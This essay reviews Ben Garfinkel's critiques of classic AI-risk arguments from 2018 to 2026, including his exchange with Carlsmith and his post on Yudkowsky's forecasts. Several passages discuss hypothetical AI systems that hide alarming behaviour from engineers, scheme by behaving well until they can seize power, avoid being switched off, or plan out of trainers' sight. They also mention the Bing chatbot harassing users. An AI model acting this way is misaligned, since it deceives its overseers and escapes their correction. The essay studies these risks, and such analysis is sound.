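Another reader asked about a vastly more capable version of the algorithm that selects posts for Facebook users. Garfinkel assumed that developers would train it to lengthen single browsing sessions, and thought it might then cause addiction or polarisation but would not make long-term plans. The reader replied that Facebook wants people to keep coming back for months, so it has a reason to train for longer-term results. The reader added that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid doing anything alarming where engineers might see it.

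This is the best of the replies, because gradual progress protects people only if early failures are visible and resemble the later, more dangerous ones. Garfinkel was in effect predicting that AI systems would be bad at deception before they were good at it. That prediction is reasonable, but it concerned systems that did not exist in 2020, so no argument about *Superintelligence* could settle it.

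People would also have to act on what they saw. One participant pointed out that companies running recommendation systems or trading stocks can profit while harming users or other investors. Garfinkel's reasoning works well for the cleaning robot, whose buyer suffers when it misbehaves, but less well when a system harms somebody else.

A reader suggested that a lead of a few months might be enough for one system to dominate. Garfinkel was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that, but he agreed that many badly misaligned systems would be an existential risk even if none dominated. He wrote that endangered gorillas should not count on warring human communities to balance each other out. The danger therefore does not require a single jump, but without one the classic argument needs some other reason to think that people would fail to correct the problem in time.

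### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The classic argument rests largely on two ideas from Bostrom's book. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give a system the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. For example, a paperclip maker and a system for proving theorems could both have reason to seize control.

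Garfinkel's main criticism was that the classic arguments are about possible goals, while the risk depends on the goals that developers actually produce. Most possible arrangements of steel and glass would collapse, but it doesn't follow that the buildings architects design are likely to. Similarly, even if most possible goals would make a powerful system dangerous, the goals engineers produce may not, because engineers don't choose them at random.

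He also identified a stronger claim, which he called the process orthogonality thesis, that making a system capable and giving it a goal are separate processes. Garfinkel thought this was usually false, because a single step of training tends to change both. A reader brought up Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as a possible exception. Garfinkel accepted that a minus sign in the right place might turn it into a program that tried to lose and was fairly good at losing, but he maintained that goals and abilities mostly develop together.

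One reader worried that, if the two develop together, developers may find that they can build powerful systems only with goals they do not want. Garfinkel replied that no sane person would then have a reason to build such a system. He considered two exceptions, a state that wanted a doomsday weapon as a deterrent and a group that wanted to end the world, and thought both unlikely. His reply assumes that developers would know the goals were bad, but in a treacherous turn they would not know this beforehand.

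Another reader argued that the classic claims were correct but that people had applied them too literally. Garfinkel largely agreed, except that he thought the prediction of sudden growth concentrated in one place might be false. He wrote that he did not dispute either of Bostrom's theses as usually stated, but that they were "not nearly sufficient" to establish a high level of risk. He still saw some merit in the basic intuition that people could not stop systems more powerful than themselves if the systems' goals differed from theirs, and that small but disastrous differences might be hard to rule out.

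This part of his critique holds up best, because he pointed out a missing step and none of these replies supplied it. The most promising candidate for that step was a newer argument about mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with an internal goal different from the one it was trained on. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. Garfinkel thought nobody had yet worked the argument out properly, but acknowledged it might count against his optimism. He also warned that people who had taken years to notice the flaws in the old arguments might be no better at judging new ones.

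Another complaint was that Garfinkel had misdescribed the texts. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI*, a LessWrong post that accompanied 80 minutes of video, says that several of the arguments he criticised appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in *The AI Foom Debate*, an exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson about sudden jumps. The post's author also objected that a spoken interview lacks precise references. Lempel replied with links to Garfinkel's written versions. The post's author had dismissed these early on but now agreed to read them carefully.

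The complaint about references is fair, but even if Bostrom never said that developers would add goals at the end, the classic argument still needs a reason to expect bad goals to survive development. The author's criticism of one of Garfinkel's answers is more damaging. Lempel had asked what would happen if narrow AI systems became very good at programming AI, and Garfinkel had replied in general terms about science. Lempel agreed that he should have pressed the point. AI that improves AI is the classic explanation of how a sudden jump could happen, so anyone sceptical of such jumps needs a good answer to it.

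### Garfinkel's estimate of the risk

In 2020, Garfinkel estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. Toby Ord, later a member of GovAI's board, had put the risk from unaligned AI at about 10%. A reader who collected such estimates had found only one lower than Garfinkel's. Garfinkel considered even his figure "more than high enough" to justify a lot of work, and in the interview he called it a moral outrage that the world had spent less on AI safety and governance than on the 2017 film *The Boss Baby*.

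Garfinkel's objections alone do not justify an estimate as low as 1%. Finding gaps in an argument for disaster does not show that disaster is unlikely, and he had said in 2018 that his criticisms were not decisive. The estimate also assumes that progress will be fairly smooth and that dangerous systems will show clear signs of danger early. Garfinkel believed both, but in 2020 he had much less evidence for them than for the gaps he had found.

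## Garfinkel's later views and how the objections have held up, 2021–2026

In 2020 Garfinkel was mostly criticising arguments that were several years old. A more careful argument soon followed in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. Carlsmith divided the case for concern into six premises and put a probability on each. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans knowing what they could gain from power over people. It does not depend on a sudden jump in one system's abilities.

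### The review of Carlsmith's report

Garfinkel reviewed the report by answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He found it much clearer than almost anything else on the subject, but his answers put the overall risk at less than a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|
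| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 30% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 15% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 50% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
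| All six | about 5% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% is within the range Garfinkel gave in 2020, though that range covered a whole century. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

The third premise, which Garfinkel called the most important disagreement, accounts for more of the gap than any other. Timing accounts for the second-largest share. He gave a 30% chance that such systems would be possible by 2070, which now looks much too low, but even if he had been certain they would be, his other answers would have implied a risk of less than 1.5%.

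Garfinkel still accepted that most possible goals would give a powerful system reasons to seize power. He doubted Carlsmith's further claim that a system whose goals are wrong in some way will, by default, seek power. He imagined a robot whose trainers penalise anything close to violence, as well as walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the robot learns to avoid that door but not fire exits in general. In a new building it uses the fire exit and still harms nobody. Carlsmith found the example useful and agreed that it was much less clear why a flaw of this kind would lead to power-seeking.

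Garfinkel also returned to his 2020 argument that early failures would give people warning. He argued that a system changing from a helpful assistant into one that seizes power would first make clumsy attempts to take over, which its trainers would penalise. Carlsmith replied that he was more worried about systems that behave well for bad reasons. A system trained to do science might come to want knowledge above all else, realise that people would stop it if it harmed them now, and wait. By rewarding its good behaviour, its trainers would also strengthen the scheming.

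This partly supplies the step that Garfinkel found missing in 2020, because it describes how ordinary training could produce a treacherous turn. Carlsmith granted that it was "a pretty specific kind of story" and that nobody knew whether training would produce such a goal.

Garfinkel was less confident about systems that plan, because they could rehearse bad strategies internally, where no trainer would see the clumsy early versions. He was unsure whether large neural networks would develop strong planning abilities by themselves, and wrote that the most relevant evidence would be models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think. OpenAI released such a model, o1, in 2024, and other companies followed. By Garfinkel's test, this is a reason to worry more than he did, though a limited one, because these models write out much of their reasoning in words, so their developers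 can see at least part of it.

The part of the report that changed his mind most was about why people might use systems they know to be misaligned, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend. In 2020 he had told a reader that no sane person would have a reason to build a powerful system with unwanted goals. Carlsmith argued, and Garfinkel largely agreed, that the benefits could be very large and the competition strong, and that with many groups deciding separately, one would probably misjudge the danger.

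### Yudkowsky's track record

In the spring of 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying, in effect, that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought that many readers, especially newcomers, were adopting this view because of who held it. That June Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. His main evidence was a series of forecasts:

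- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to write an AI that would reprogram itself and soon transform the world. AI has since advanced largely through huge amounts of computing power and data.

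Garfinkel also accused Yudkowsky of treating the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive. That example is weaker because, as Garfinkel acknowledged, it counts against Yudkowsky only if Garfinkel's criticisms of those arguments are right.

The obvious objection is that Garfinkel chose the examples. He called them cherry-picked himself and said a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. The examples show that Yudkowsky has been badly overconfident about dangerous technology more than once, but they cannot show that he is no more reliable than other researchers, because Garfinkel did not examine anyone else's record in the same way. After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not done enough to defend his main claim.

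A poor forecast does not refute an argument, either. Garfinkel agreed, recommended that people read Yudkowsky's arguments, and said that his post mostly did not engage with them. His evidence therefore matters mainly to people who rely on Yudkowsky's judgment instead of examining the arguments themselves.

An AI safety researcher objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original work in a new field, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but recommended discounting his probabilities while still giving his general outlook a lot of weight. The researcher argued that people mainly need experts to help them decide which ideas to take seriously.

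Garfinkel answered that being original is different from being well calibrated, and that it matters whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%. Another commenter gave the example of preventing a pandemic that would end humanity. If an AI catastrophe is 99.99% likely, this helps in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. The same work loses only half its value if the chance is 50%. The researcher's advice is good for someone choosing what to study, but a funder dividing money between AI and pandemics needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is.

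In a footnote, Garfinkel estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a "low-to-mid-single-digits probability", though he said his estimate was volatile. It was several times higher than his 2020 estimate, and he did not explain the increase in the post.

### The 2023 interview

Garfinkel gave the same range in May 2023, in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. He knew that most people in his field would give a higher number, and that many of them thought 20% reasonable. He did not think anyone could be confident in such a number, because there was no agreed starting point or way to weigh the evidence.

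Garfinkel still thought the best-known early arguments had failed, and he had a new reason for doubting the sudden jump. In the classic version, an AI improves by rewriting its own code, which makes it better at rewriting code, and so on. Modern systems get their abilities mostly from long training with large amounts of data and computing power, so changing the code does not immediately make an existing system smarter. He added that the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

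Garfinkel still disagreed with the pessimists mainly about human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model to match. If trainers consistently penalise violence and deception, the model might learn to avoid them everywhere, or only when somebody is able to stop it. He thought people dismissed the first possibility too quickly, though he said no developer should count on it.

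Garfinkel admitted that his main evidence for the hopeful possibility, human evolution, was mixed. Violence often paid off for our ancestors, yet most people today would refuse to kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for $10, even if nobody would ever know. An AI whose trainers never rewarded violence might have a stronger aversion. But some people have no such aversion, and others care about the welfare of digital minds in distant galaxies, which nobody would have predicted from what evolution rewarded. Training could produce similarly strange goals in machines that people understand poorly, and he thought it would be overconfident not to worry about that.

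Garfinkel thought closer study would probably make people less worried about AI, as he believed it had for the most extreme fears about climate change and nuclear war. He gave perhaps a 10% chance that the arguments for worrying would turn out to be very strong once someone had filled in the details. Much of his single-digit estimate of the risk may therefore come from the possibility that he was wrong about the arguments, which would explain why he criticised them so heavily but still put the risk well above zero.

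The clearest change was in Garfinkel's priorities. In 2018 he gave relatively more weight to the risk of AI making war more likely. By 2023 he thought people concerned with the long-term future should probably focus on unsafe AI systems more than on anything else, even though he considered other harms more likely. For instance, he put the chance of automation damaging democracy above 10%, since governments might no longer need people as workers or police.

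He reached this view by applying his old test of leverage. Almost nobody wants a system that does the opposite of what its owner intends. If researchers find reliable ways to build and check safe systems in time, companies will use them, and those systems can help contain any dangerous ones. If companies release powerful systems too early, the damage may be permanent. More safety research and less haste could determine which of these happens, but he could not describe anything similar that would reliably protect democracy.

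Garfinkel thought Microsoft and Google had just released chatbots too soon, Microsoft because it saw a chance to win the search market and Google because it was afraid of losing it. He could not imagine an American company releasing a product that it believed had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but he could imagine one ignoring a speculative 0.25% risk. He expected states to accept larger risks than companies, because no higher authority can hold states to an agreement and they might lose a war if they fall behind.

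He was blunt about how little anyone knew about governance. He was confident that fewer than ten people in the world understood both how American legislation works and the risks from very advanced AI. He had often asked people whether any US agency already had the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model, and mostly got blank looks. A GovAI fellow with a background in philosophy had been studying the question for two months, and Garfinkel thought the fellow probably understood it better than anyone else. He could therefore list many decisions that governments and companies had to make, but he could recommend very few answers.

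### The director's note of 2026

GovAI's annual report for 2025, published in March 2026, opened with a note by Garfinkel. He wrote that the question was no longer whether AI would transform the world, but how decision-makers could steer the change in a good direction. A year earlier he had told GovAI's supporters that its work was "only becoming more urgent over time".

Garfinkel's remark about transformation is consistent with his 2018 talk, in which he already expected AI to change the world greatly. Someone can be sure that AI will transform the world and still think an accident is unlikely.

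The second half of the sentence is further from the talk, because it takes for granted that decision-makers can make a difference, which in 2018 he wanted longtermists to prove. But the standard is lower now, since a government can improve how AI affects jobs or security over the next decade without foreseeably affecting the far future. A director thanking donors is also unlikely to dwell on the possibility that the work makes no difference.

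### Sudden jumps

Garfinkel's doubts about one system leaping far ahead of all others have held up well so far. AI has improved over years, and the public could use products built on it as it improved. When Microsoft released its chatbot in 2023, Google rushed to release its own. This is closer to his picture of many systems of intermediate skill than to the "brain in a box" scenario. But this evidence doesn't rule out a much stronger system inside one company, or a jump later.

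The classic scenario was also extreme. In 2023, Garfinkel compared it to the world economy growing roughly a thousandfold in a day, so progress could speed up greatly and still fall well short of it. He acknowledged that a smaller jump might be enough to make the risk severe.

AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest case for Garfinkel to answer. He addressed it only in general terms in 2020, and his later point about code does not resolve it, because a model can design better training methods without rewriting itself.

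If all the leading companies get a similar boost from it, progress could become very fast without any of them getting far ahead. Garfinkel would then have been right to doubt that a single system would dominate, but his main reason for optimism would be weaker, since it depended on people having years to notice and correct mistakes.

### Goals and training

Current models can follow long, subtle instructions that nobody could turn into exact rules. This supports Garfinkel's 2018 point about learning preferences from examples, but it does not show whether a model will act on what it has learned.

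By 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had unexpectedly harassed users over whether the second *Avatar* film had come out, a small example of unwanted behaviour. Garfinkel mentioned the case on the podcast *Hear This Idea* as one of several kinds of evidence that nobody knew how to weigh.

The case fits his prediction that early failures would be visible and fairly harmless. It provides little evidence for or against Carlsmith's worry, because an openly rude chatbot is not hiding anything.

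His fire-exit example depended on an aversion to violence carrying over to new situations even when a narrower lesson did not. Carlsmith agreed that this might work and called it one of his main sources of optimism, but he was unsure whether an aversion learned this way would last as systems became more capable. He also pointed out that trainers cannot penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because a useful system has to do some of it, such as gathering new information.

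Good behaviour in ordinary use cannot settle the disagreement, because a system that would misbehave only when it had the opportunity would behave just as well until then. Evidence about a model's goals would have to come from another source, such as a better understanding of how it reaches its decisions. In 2023 Garfinkel thought that process was still poorly understood.
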